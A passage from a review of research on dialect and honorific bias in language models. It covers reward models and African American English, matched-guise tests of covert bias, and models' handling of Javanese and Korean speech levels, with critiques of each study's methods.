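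gradient = part common to all texts + part due to meaning + part due to surface form

Two SAE questions from one benchmark can share much of their surface form, while an SAE question and its AAE version share meaning. Yang's result shows that the shared form matters more, though the shared meaning may still matter.

A fairer baseline would pair an SAE question with the AAE version of a *different* question, so that dialect differs in both comparisons and only the meaning changes. If those pairs had a similarity of 0.25, the 0.35 for matched pairs would be evidence that the model picks up their shared meaning. If they also scored 0.35, Yang's reading would be much stronger. Yang hypothesizes an advantage "after controlling for dialect", but the published comparison lacks this control.

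Size could matter too. Kazdan and colleagues found that gradients in weaker models mostly follow surface features such as language and capitalisation, so the gradients of a text and its translation can be no more similar than those of two unrelated texts. In more capable models, texts with the same meaning had more similar gradients. Yang's largest model in this test had 12 billion parameters, so today's leading models might behave differently.

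Gradient similarity had almost no relation to whether a model answered correctly. It averaged 0.348 for questions that a model got right in both varieties and 0.354 for the others. Yang takes this to mean that the training signal is distorted on both easy and hard questions. It could equally mean that the measure is largely unrelated to the accuracy gap.

### Reward models

Yang gave ten reward models ReDial questions, each followed by its correct answer, once with the question in SAE and once in AAE. Eight models scored the two versions differently on average, five in favour of SAE and three in favour of AAE. The direction also depended on the task. SAE scored higher by 0.43 in programming, while AAE scored higher by 0.08 in logic and 0.14 in planning, and the difference in maths could be chance. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

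A second test scored single words and fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Those that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored on average about 0.27 standard deviations higher than those that occurred only in the SAE texts, such as "calculate" and "regardless". This is weak evidence of a preference for dialect, since "calculate" is an odd answer to that question in any variety of English.

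Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about 17 reward models. They used 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and converted the prompts and replies into AAE by rule. They measured accuracy as how often a model gave the better reply the higher score. All 17 were less accurate in AAE, by 4 points on average, and the loss was significant for 12. One model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the reply that gave a PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

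All 17 models also scored SAE replies above the same replies converted to AAE, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the prompt was in AAE, so training on their scores would push a chatbot towards answering AAE speakers in SAE.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Yang changed the prompt and kept the reply fixed, while Mire and colleagues changed the replies. Training compares the scores of replies to the same prompt, so a reward model that added 0.43 to every reply to an SAE prompt would leave their order unchanged. Yang's measurement is therefore weak evidence about what a main model would learn, whereas a preference for SAE replies would directly affect what it learns.

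Mire and colleagues' preference results also have a weakness, because their text conversion respelled words to suggest pronunciation as well as changing the grammar. In an earlier check of the respelling rules, AAE speakers rated the output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One converted reply spells "upload" as "uploat". A reward model that scores such text lower may be penalising the strange spelling rather than the dialect. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six of the models favoured SAE, nine favoured AAE and two showed no clear preference. Those pairs had no prompts, unlike the text that reward models normally score, so the results don't rule out bias, but they do show that the uniform preference for SAE depends on the kind of text.

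A reward model's preference for replies in SAE would not by itself make a language model get AAE questions wrong. The reward model's lower accuracy in ranking replies might cause such errors if training included enough AAE prompts for the ranking mistakes to matter. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the data used to train reward models.

### What happens when a model reads the question

A language model processes text in layers, each passing a list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. Yang compared these states for SAE texts and altered versions of them. Similarity was low in the first layer, where the tokens differ, rose quickly in the middle layers and fell again near the end. At the final layer, the dialect versions were closer to SAE than ten of the eleven kinds of character noise and translation were.

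This evidence suggests that the models represent much of what an SAE text and its dialect version have in common, which is another reason to doubt the stronger reading of the gradients. Yet AAE lowered accuracy on ReDial by about three points, more than any of the noise or translations did. Because the comparison averages hidden states over a whole text, misreading a single phrase, such as the one that states how many boxes a baker sold, would barely change the average but could still make the answer wrong.

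Yang also trained a simple classifier to predict the dialect of a question from the model's hidden state at the point where it answers. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time with ordinary tokens and at least 86% with character input, so the hidden state still contains information about the dialect at that point. A model would need this information to reply in the user's own variety, so its presence is not in itself a fault. The classifier cannot show whether the information contributes to wrong answers.

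### Experiments that would separate the causes

Yang's measurements don't establish the study's conclusion that the disadvantage builds up at every step of a model's making. Loss, gradients and hidden states all depend on the same finished parameters, so differences in all three could have a single origin. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the study can't identify when the disparities arise. Scarce pretraining text is the best-supported explanation so far, because AAE is rare in the open collections and base models already predict it badly. Bypassing the tokenizer's word fragments doesn't remove the accuracy gap. But nobody has shown that adding AAE text to pretraining, with everything else held constant, would close the gap.

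Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, show how to run such an experiment. They pretrained a small BERT model for each tokenizer, using the same 750 million tokens of text. They varied the size of the token list, the text used to build it, and the rule that divides text into word-like units before the tokenizer splits it further. Their tests included questions converted by rule into five dialects. The rule for dividing text affected performance most. Because the models differed only in their tokenizers, they could attribute differences between the models to the tokenizer, including any effect it had during training. Each model took less than 15 hours to train on one graphics processor, so repeating the work with more conditions is practical.

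The missing condition is the amount of dialect in the pretraining text. A researcher could train four groups of models, pairing each of two tokenizers, one built from SAE alone and one from equal parts SAE and AAE, with pretraining text containing either 0.01% or 10% AAE. Matched rewrites would keep the subject matter the same, and several runs in each group would show how much the gap varies by chance. If the tokenizer is responsible, the balanced one should narrow the gap at both AAE levels, and if scarcity is responsible, the extra AAE should narrow it with either tokenizer. The balanced tokenizer might instead help only when the pretraining text contains enough AAE, which studies of finished models could not detect.

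To test the reward stage as well, the researcher would then train two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one with a reward model built from SAE preferences and the other with a reward model built from matched preferences in both varieties, and measure the gap before and after this training. Models small enough to train this many times could not solve ReDial's planning problems, so the first results would cover loss and simple questions.

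## How models reply to dialect speakers and judge them

Accuracy scores don't measure the language and tone of a model's reply or how the model rates the person who wrote to it, and both matter to dialect speakers.

### Replies in the standard variety

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, studied how GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now long out of date, replied to ten varieties of English. They gave GPT-3.5 about 50 letters, text messages or social media posts in each variety, and counted ten distinctive features in the messages and in the replies. Replies to Standard American English contained 78% as many of these features as the messages did, and replies to Standard British English contained 72%. The figure was 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan, and between 2% and 4% for African American, Irish, Jamaican, Scottish and Singaporean English.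 Kenyan writers, for example, left out an article in 19 messages ("All I wish you is happy stay"), but GPT-3.5 did so in only one reply. Most of the dialect features in the replies were words copied from the message, such as *nyama choma*, a Kenyan dish of grilled meat.

These figures exaggerate how well GPT-3.5 adapted to British users. Most of the British features GPT-3.5 kept are also normal in SAE, so a model that wrote only SAE would score well on both measures. Spelling is a better test. About 45% of the British messages had distinctively British spelling, compared with about 5% of the replies. For Indian English, the share fell from 59% of messages to 9% of replies. Training may contribute to the drop, since some reward models score SAE replies higher.

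Speakers of each variety then rated the replies on five-point scales. On average, they rated GPT-3.5's replies to the eight other varieties as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than its replies to the two standard ones, and as showing 9% less understanding of the message. They also rated these replies as 10% more respectful. AAE speakers, however, did not find the replies more stereotyping. Each group rated only replies to its own variety, so some of the differences could come from groups using the scales differently. The messages also differed in kind, with those in the standard varieties taken from Reddit posts and those in Indian and Nigerian English from personal letters.

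Asking the model to imitate the user's style made some of this worse. Raters found that GPT-3.5's imitations showed 6% less understanding and 9% more stereotyping than its ordinary replies. GPT-4's imitations showed 10% more understanding than GPT-3.5's, but 18% more stereotyping. The increase in stereotyping was 39% for the standard varieties and 14% for the others, so GPT-4 seems to have caricatured speakers of all the varieties, including SAE.

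### Recognising which variety a user writes

A model that doesn't recognise a user's variety can misunderstand a simple request. Someone who asks a shopping assistant for "red pants" wants trousers if they are American and underwear if they are British. *DialectLLM* includes DialectLLM-Bench, a benchmark of conversations in nine national varieties of English. It has two tasks, naming the variety and choosing the reply that suits the user from several candidates, each in a different variety.

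The best of the 17 models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.1, identified the variety of English correctly only about 70% of the time. Canadian English was the hardest. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it 33% of the time and labelled it American 31% of the time, and Qwen3-235B labelled it American 69% of the time. This confusion may do little harm, because written Canadian and American English differ in few ways. Models also tended to label Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British. Some small models did this so often that they scored lower than if they had always answered "British".

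Although the second task is called response generation, models pick a reply from a list, which they can do without being able to write one. Language models also wrote the conversations, using rules that linguists had approved, and real text appears to be harder. Training on these conversations raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from about 30% to about 90% on the benchmark's shortest conversations, but only from 39% to 58% on natural text from six countries. The benchmark results do not cover today's leading models.

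### Rewriting a user's own text

Standardisation is when a model replaces dialect forms with standard ones without being asked to. It shows clearly when people ask a model to improve their writing. An Indian office worker might write "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest", a polite way of asking a colleague to do what is necessary and reply soon. A model may change this to "Please complete the task & respond promptly".

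Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, listed 108 words, phrases and constructions that mark a text as Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English. Five small open models rewrote 1,490 texts under each of three instructions, producing 22,350 rewrites. On average, a rewrite dropped 10.26% of the original's markers. When the models were told to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct", the average loss ranged from 3.5% for Qwen3-8B to 20.5% for Mistral-7B.

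These averages greatly understate the loss. The texts contained only 624 markers, so at least 58% of the texts had none, and the sample sizes in the statistical tests indicate that the averages include those texts. Under the "professional" instruction, the models removed 53.1% of all markers. They removed 71.5% of politeness markers such as "kindly", 56.3% of grammatical markers such as "discuss about", and 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary.

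A user who asks for correct grammar may want "discuss about" changed to "discuss". But the models also sometimes changed "Respected sir" to "Hello", which is less respectful, when asked for a more professional email. Telling the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice and regional expressions reduced the average loss by 29%. No speakers of these varieties judged the rewrites, so the ranking of models is uncertain. Qwen3-8B kept the most markers, but its rewrites were the least similar in meaning to the originals, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with 0.86 for Mistral-7B. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* examines the same behavior in AAE.

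### Whether a model should reply in dialect

When someone writes to a model in a dialect, the three main proposals are that it should reply in the same dialect (mirroring), reply in the standard variety, or let the user choose.

One argument for replying in a user's own dialect is that a standard reply is not neutral. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that models which default to the standard reinforce the idea that some ways of communicating are correct or superior. When models also perform worse in other varieties, users have to "digitally code switch" to get good service. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) discusses the same default in terms of the "myth of the standard language", the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green's name for the belief that one variety is inherently better than others. Another argument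 is that people adapt to each other's speech in ordinary conversation, and some users are pleased when a model does so. A Nigerian rater in Fleisig and colleagues' study was glad that ChatGPT was almost responding "like people like me".

The main argument for replying in the standard variety is that imitating a dialect risks caricature. AAE speakers know when to switch and how far to go, but as one told researchers, "a chatbot can't make those tweaks". Another was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots producing AAE, and a Singaporean called one reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy". Models that often misidentify dialects would also reply in the wrong one, and an Irish user has more reason to complain about a reply full of Scottish grammar than about one in standard English.

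Evidence from linguists and speakers supports this caution about grammar. In *DialectLLM*, linguists judged that models should avoid up to 90% of a dialect's recorded grammatical features, depending on the dialect, even when users write them. Speakers of six varieties compared two versions of a model's reply, one with all the features that users might write and one with only those the linguists thought suitable for a model. They preferred the milder version in 81% of comparisons and the fuller one in 4%. Both versions kept local spelling and vocabulary, and speakers weren't offered a plain SAE reply, so the result doesn't show that they want SAE. An Indian user could reasonably want standard grammar with Indian vocabulary and British spelling.

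Dialect in a reply can also work better in speech than in writing. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to convert chatbot replies into light, medium or heavy AAE, and asked AAE speakers to rate them. The written AAE chatbots often did worse than one that used SAE, but spoken chatbots did better with an African American voice and some AAE features. Spelling may explain the difference. The most common change in the written replies was respelling words to suggest pronunciation, which happened more than three times per turn in the heavy versions. Spoken replies don't need odd spellings because the voice conveys the pronunciation.

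Letting users choose has the most direct support from speakers. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations, including emails, text messages, customer service and teaching. They could choose mainstream US English, AAE, automatic adaptation to the user, a user-controlled switch, or no preference. In most situations, more people chose mainstream English or the switch than the other options. Respondents preferred mainstream English for email and found automatic adaptation more acceptable in text messages. Developers would still have to set a default, though, and many users will probably never change it.

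On this evidence, a model should by default reply in the user's local standard, with its spelling and vocabulary, and use dialect when asked. The case for mirroring the user's dialect is stronger in casual conversation and in speech. Whatever variety a model replies in, it still has to understand the user's. The German speakers in a survey that Platzgummer and colleagues discuss cared more about this than about dialect output. When rewriting a user's text, a model should keep the user's own forms unless asked to change them, because the text goes out under the user's name.

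### The matched-guise method

Since about 1960, researchers have studied attitudes to language with the matched-guise technique. Listeners hear a speaker say the same thing in two languages or dialects, usually without knowing it is the same person, and rate the speaker's intelligence, honesty and other traits each time. Differences in the ratings reflect attitudes to the languages or dialects.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this technique to language models. They put a text into a prompt such as "A person who says … is" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in AAE and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in SAE. The prompt never mentions race or dialect. For each adjective,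 the score is an average over all the pairs:

association with AAE = average of log (probability after the AAE text / probability after the SAE text)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.002 after an AAE text and 0.001 after the SAE version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model associates the word more with AAE. Covert dialect bias is a less favourable judgement that a model draws from dialect alone, with no group named.

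The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They compared the adjectives the models most associated with AAE with those in the Princeton Trilogy, a series of surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. The models' adjectives were more negative than those in any of the surveys, and for the older models they included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models' adjectives were much more positive. The contrast was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained on human preferences. Their strongest associations were all positive when the prompt named African Americans and all negative when it contained AAE.

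The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. They associated AAE most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs that need a university degree, such as professor, psychologist and economist. In hypothetical murder trials, the models chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAE. The job scores shifted only slightly on average, by −0.046. If this is a log ratio like the adjective score, the models gave a typical job about 4% to 5% less probability after AAE. The study is strong evidence that these models make these associations, but weaker evidence about how often the associations would change a real hiring decision.

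### Rating two writers side by side

Models can show a stronger bias when they compare people directly, as employers and teachers often do. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to rate the AAE tweets and SAE versions in Groenwold and colleagues' collection from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models rated each tweet alone, then rated the two versions together. The researchers reported the difference between the AAE and SAE ratings as Cohen's *d*, the average difference between paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

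When the models rated tweets one at a time, tweets in Standard American English scored higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones, mostly with small or medium effects. The largest differences were in how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated the tweets seemed. When DeepSeek-V3 rated tweets side by side, its effect sizes grew by an average of 52% and exceeded 0.5 on 11 of the 12 traits, up from 8. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B also showed larger differences on most traits in side-by-side ratings, but the increase was weaker or absent in other Llama models.

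These ratings were of the tweets' content, and calling a tweet less sophisticated is not quite the same as calling its writer less intelligent. The comparison also placed texts with the same meaning side by side, so only style distinguished them. Real applicants also differ in what they say, so dialect might matter less in an actual shortlist.

Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the same score it had given the SAE version. When the model rated tweets alone, this reduced the average difference for about half the traits but increased it for others. The results were even less consistent when the model rated tweets side by side.

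Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, also had models compare two writers. They took 350 Wikipedia passages in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German, and paired each with a version in standard German. Ten models first assigned adjectives to one writer or the other. In a second task, they wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a decision, such as which of the two should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers. The decision score is:

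bias = (stereotypical decisions − opposite decisions) / all decisions

GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the decisions about education, meaning it assigned the dialect writer the job associated with less education about 95% of the time. Across the models and traits, nearly all results were significantly biased toward human stereotypes. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

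A score near 1 means that a model makes the same choice almost every time, but its preference may be slight. When the model has to pick one writer for each job, even a slight preference can decide every case. A hiring system that consistently broke ties against dialect writers would still exclude many of them.

### Naming a race and naming a dialect

Hofmann and colleagues found that models' stereotypes were less negative when the prompts named African Americans than when they used AAE without naming the group. Bui and colleagues found the reverse for German. Bias usually increased when they replaced the sample texts with descriptions such as "writes in Alemannic German dialect". Among the decision-task comparisons that differed significantly, 88% showed stronger bias when the dialect was named. In Kondapally and colleagues' study, labelling tweets as AAE and SAE increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3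 and GPT-4o-mini in side-by-side ratings, but reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B when they rated tweets one at a time.

Both later studies present their findings as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues', but Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group in their prompts, whereas the later studies named a dialect. Developers have worked to stop models from disparaging racial groups but, Bui and colleagues suggest, have largely overlooked dialect. A model could therefore give a polite answer about African Americans and still rate a writer lower when the prompt describes the text as AAE.

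### Group stereotypes and unfamiliar text

Bui and colleagues tested whether models rate dialect writers lower simply because their text looks like bad spelling. They altered about half the words in the standard German texts, with typing errors or with missing, extra or replaced words. The models were more biased against real dialect than against the altered text on every trait except friendliness. Hofmann and colleagues also found that neither noisy text nor a general bias against dialects adequately explained their results for AAE.

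In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) looked for stereotypes about particular groups by adding two Nigerian varieties. Nigerian Standard English is the prestigious variety used in schools and offices, while many people look down on Nigerian Pidgin as "broken English". They took 260 AAE tweets and their SAE versions from Groenwold and colleagues' collection, and used a language model to translate the SAE versions into the two Nigerian varieties. They then measured the log probability that ten open models gave to adjectives describing a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. The table shows the average change compared with SAE.

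| Role | Adjectives | AAE | Nigerian Pidgin | Nigerian Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | negative | +0.032 | +0.181 | −0.071 |
| Tenant | positive | −0.219 | +0.098 | +0.159 |
| Neighbour | negative | +0.215 | +0.086 | −0.236 |
| Neighbour | positive | −0.097 | +0.063 | −0.018 |
| Roommate | negative | +0.198 | +0.112 | −0.180 |
| Roommate | positive | −0.054 | +0.071 | +0.024 |

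AAE made negative words more likely and positive words less likely for tenants, neighbours and roommates. Pidgin made both kinds more likely, so its net penalty is close to zero. In the roommate test, "loud" and "quiet" rose by almost the same amount. Abdullah and Orji report that the models favoured speakers of Nigerian Standard English as tenants but penalised them as neighbours and roommates. That penalty comes mostly from averaging positive and negative adjectives, which counts a fall in negative words against the speaker. When the two kinds are separated, the results are favourable to Nigerian Standard English except for a very small fall in positive words for neighbours.

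The choice of words is better evidence of stereotypes than the averages. For Pidgin, the largest increases were in "corrupt" and "lazy" for tenants and "foreign" for neighbours. For AAE, the largest increase for neighbours was in "shady". But the overall effects were small, only modestly larger than the changes from replacing the dialect sentences with statements of trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue.

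Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) quotes Orji as saying that any difference in the study's results "has to come from the dialect and nothing else". That is doubtful for the Nigerian varieties, because only their sentences were written by a language model. The Nigerian Standard English sentences were easier for the models to predict than the SAE ones (average perplexity 46, compared with 71). Their favourable scores may be partly due to the polish of machine-written text.

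Few of these studies measure how people would rate the same texts. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) did so with emails by learners of Japanese, which are not dialect but raise the same problem. Native speakers had rewritten each email, keeping the content the same. The researchers showed 1,536 Japanese people and six models one email at a time and asked them to rate the writer on five-point scales. People rated the learners 1.11 points lower than the native speakers for fluency, 0.57 lower for status (intelligence, competence and education) and 0.49 lower for solidarity (how approachable, trustworthy and considerate they seemed).

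A lower fluency rating for a learner may be accurate, but imperfect Japanese is poor evidence of low intelligence or untrustworthiness. All six models rated the learners lower on all three scales, though mostly by a smaller margin than people did. GPT-5.4 was an exception on status, with a gap of 0.62 points. The models also rated learners differently depending on their first language, which people did not do to a significant extent. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a similar pattern in speech. Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers, although they all read the same text aloud.

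At most 11% of the models' explanations of their ratings mentioned the writer's competence, so reading them would not have revealed the status gap. Neither the people nor the models had any information about who wrote the emails, so removing names from job applications would not prevent this kind of penalty.

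## Recognising and producing honorific levels

In the simplest tests of honorifics, researchers either give a model a sentence and ask which level it uses, or name a level and check whether the model keeps to it. The model doesn't have to judge the relationship between the people involved.

### Telling Javanese levels apart

Farhansyah and colleagues collected 4,024 Javanese sentences, mostly from a printed dictionary that labels its examples by honorific level. They named the collection Unggah-Ungguh, after the Javanese term for speech etiquette. They then asked seven models to label each sentence with one of four levels, which the prompt listed but did not explain. The table shows how often three of the models were right.

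| Level | Sentences | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ngoko | 1,419 | 91.1% | 80.0% | 87.7% |
| ngoko alus | 590 | 0% | 43.1% | 0% |
| krama | 1,414 | 26.0% | 10.5% | 34.4% |
| krama alus | 601 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 0% |
| All | 4,024 | 53.5% | 50.7% | 43.0% |

GPT-4o had the best overall score, but a program that always answered "ngoko" would have scored 35%. GPT-4o never identified ngoko alus, labelling 44% of those sentences krama alus, 31% ngoko and 24% krama. The two alus levels share respectful words such as *dhahar*, so GPT-4o may have relied more on those words than on the endings.

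Farhansyah and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards ngoko, probably because most Javanese training text is at that level. This fits Sailor2 8B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, which labelled almost 90% of the sentences ngoko. It fits GPT-4o less well. Judging from the published scores, GPT-4o used the labels krama alus and ngoko about 1,650 times each, which is nearly three times too often for krama alus but only slightly too often for ngoko. It seems to have labelled most sentences as either plain or very polite, and to have been poor at recognising the levels in between.

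The sentences contain enough information to tell the levels apart. A simple program that looked up each word's level in a dictionary scored 88.4%. Javanese DistilBERT, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned on 80% of the collection, scored 95.65% on the rest. Some of the test sentences also appeared in the training data at another level, but the model still scored 93.1% when the researchers put all versions of a sentence either in the training data or in the test data. The fine-tuned model had an advantage over GPT-4o because it had learned from more than 3,000 labelled examples from the same books.

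### Rewriting and translating between levels

In the second task, the models rewrote each sentence at a different honorific level. The researchers used BLEU to measure how much the rewrites overlapped with a reference, and also calculated the score for copying the input unchanged.

| Rewriting | Copying the input | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ngoko to ngoko alus | 30.33 | 23.74 |
| ngoko to krama | 10.07 | 22.88 |
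| ngoko to krama alus | 8.23 | 19.72 |
| krama to krama alus | 31.46 | 32.60 |
| krama alus to krama | 31.37 | 25.55 |
| krama alus to ngoko | 8.15 | 29.92 |

Copying ngoko text unchanged scores 30.33 BLEU as a translation into ngoko alus, even though the level is wrong, because the two levels share most of their words. GPT-4o's attempts score only 23.74, though they may not be worse than copying, since BLEU can also penalise a correct rewrite. Comparing unadjusted scores across directions is also misleading. GPT-4o beats copying by 11.5 points from ngoko to krama alus and by only 1.1 from krama to krama alus, yet its unadjusted score is lower for the former (19.72) than for the latter (32.60). Across all twelve directions, GPT-4o beats copying in nine, Gemini 1.5 Pro in four and the five open models in none.

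GPT-4o was partly successful in rewriting the ngoko sentence *Rambutmu ambune kok wangi, nganggo sampo apa?* ("Your hair smells nice, what shampoo do you use?") in krama alus. It correctly changed "your" to the respectful *panjenengan*, but left *rambut* ("hair") and *nganggo* ("use") unchanged, where the reference has *rikma* and *ngagem*. It also wrote *punapa* for "what" where the reference has *menapa*, a variant of the same polite word, and BLEU counts that as an error. A fairer test would check separately whether the rewrite has the right level and whether it keeps the meaning. The study's classifier could have done the first check, but it was used only on conversations.

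The third task was translation to and from Indonesian, which has no comparable system of levels. GPT-4o scored 38.3 BLEU when translating ngoko into Indonesian and 27.5 for krama alus. When translating from Indonesian, it scored 27.8 for ngoko and between 14.3 and 15.6 for the other three levels. It was therefore better at translating from the respectful levels than into them. The open models did much worse. One, a version of Gemma 2 adapted for Indonesian languages, mistranslated *jeruk* ("orange") as *jambu* ("guava").

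### Conversations in Javanese

For the last task, Farhansyah and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios, each with two speakers, their roles and a situation. The model wrote one line for each speaker, and the fine-tuned classifier checked each line's level. For example, when a teacher asks a student what he has eaten, the teacher should speak ngoko and the student krama. The table gives the share of lines at the correct level. The first row gives the score a model would get by writing every line in ngoko, which is the correct level for 69 of speaker A's lines and 97 of speaker B's.

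| Model | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Always ngoko | 43.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.1% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.3% | 60.0% |
| Sailor2 8B | 48.8% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6% | 55.0% |
| SahabatAI (Llama 3 8B) | 41.9% | 57.5% |
| SahabatAI (Gemma 2 9B) | 41.3% | 58.8% |

No model beat the always-ngoko score for speaker B, and the largest improvement for speaker A was nine lines out of 160. The models did sometimes use other levels. In one of Gemini's conversations, a grandchild politely promises to study hard with *Inggih, Mbah. Kula badhe sregep sinau*. But their correct choices at these levels were too few, or too often offset by mistakes in ngoko, to raise the total much. Hints about when to use each level did not reliably help.

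The researchers write that models did better for speaker A than for speaker B, although every model in their table has a higher score for B. Both can be true because B's lines reportedly scored higher only at the ngoko level, and ngoko is the right answer for far more of B's lines than A's. B's overall scores are therefore higher even if the models were worse at writing B's lines at every other level.

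The classifier may also be less reliable on these conversations than on sentences from books. In the teacher and student scenario, one SahabatAI model had the teacher mix the polite *nggih* ("yes") and *sampeyan* ("you") with the ngoko *wis mangan* ("have eaten"). The classifier has to give such a sentence a single level, although a Javanese reader would probably call it a mixture. Many of the conversations also contained Indonesian words.

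### Keeping to a Korean level

Newer models have been more thoroughly tested in Korean. *KITE* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) includes 25 tasks such as changing "I had a really good time yesterday" from polite to casual speech. A model can pass such a test without being able to distinguish the two polite levels, haeyo and hapsyo.

Jeong and colleagues, from the Korean university KAIST and the carmaker BMW, tested that distinction. They gave 11 models questions a driver might ask about navigation or how the car works, and told them to reply in a randomly assigned level (hae, haeyo or hapsyo). The table shows the share of replies that kept to the assigned level throughout.

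| Model | hapsyo | haeyo | hae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 81% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 83% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80% | 71% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64% | 43% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73% | 20% | 72% |
| HCX-DASH-002 | 83% | 52% | 71% |
| EXAONE 4.0.1 32B | 77% | 34% | 82% |
| Solar Pro 3 | 79% | 20% | 65% |
| HCX-007 | 24% | 22% | 75% |
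| Kanana 1.5 15.7B | 29% | 7% | 77% |

The average score was 85% for hae, 65% for hapsyo and 47% for haeyo. Jeong and colleagues report that the models often confused the two polite levels, hapsyo and haeyo. Llama-3.3-70B and Solar Pro 3 did much better in hapsyo than in haeyo, so they may tend to use the more formal level by mistake, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. The last five models in the table, all from Korean companies, averaged only 27% in haeyo, compared with 64% for the other six. Some of these five are much smaller than the leading international models, so the gap doesn't show that training by a Korean company is a disadvantage.

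This all-or-nothing scoring makes the models look worse than a sentence-by-sentence score would. If a reply has four sentences, and each has an independent 96% chance of being at the right level, only 85% of replies will pass. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 86% in haeyo could therefore mean that it made few mistakes. Kanana's 7% can't be explained this way, since even in four-sentence replies about half the sentences would have to be wrong.

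How much these mistakes matter depends on which level the assistant slips into. A haeyo sentence in a hapsyo reply is still polite, so it is less likely to offend a driver than a sudden switch to hae. Carmakers may still care about the smaller slip, because they choose a level to give the assistant a consistent character. Jeong and colleagues describe hapsyo as suitable for greetings and safety alerts, and haeyo as a common default for friendly assistants.

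### Judges that made the same mistake

Jeong and colleagues first tried using language models to grade the replies, and found that these judges also confused haeyo and hapsyo. Three people had marked each of 251 replies, 54 of them for hapsyo. On average, eight candidate judges agreed with the human majority 81% of the time for hae, 71% for haeyo and 56% for hapsyo.

People accepted 21 of the 54 replies (39%) as hapsyo. Three of the judges agreed with people on 39% of the replies, the same score they would have got by accepting every reply. GPT-5 mini agreed on only 48%. These judges probably took any polite reply to be hapsyo.

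A simple check of sentence endings fixed most of this. GPT-4o mini splits the reply into sentences, and a program checks how each one ends. A reply that should be in hapsyo fails if a sentence ends in *-yo*, the mark of haeyo. The judges then consider only the replies that pass. This raised average agreement with people across the three levels from 0.69 to 0.94, and GPT-5 mini's agreement on hapsyo from 0.48 to 1.00.

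The check relies on the judges to separate hae from hapsyo when a sentence ends in *-da* or *-kka*, because it lists both as possible endings for either level. The researchers also added the check after seeing the judges fail on these replies and then measured the improvement on the same replies, so agreement could be somewhat lower on new ones. People also found hapsyo harder to judge than hae. At least one of the three disagreed on 14 of the 54 hapsyo replies, compared with 3 of the 101 hae replies.

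For the final scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 voted on each reply. Two of these models were also being tested, which could have biased the scores in their favour, although the endings check limits how lenient a judge can be. Without that check, the judges would probably have passed many haeyo replies as hapsyo and hidden the main weakness the test found.

### Whether the level of a question affects the answer

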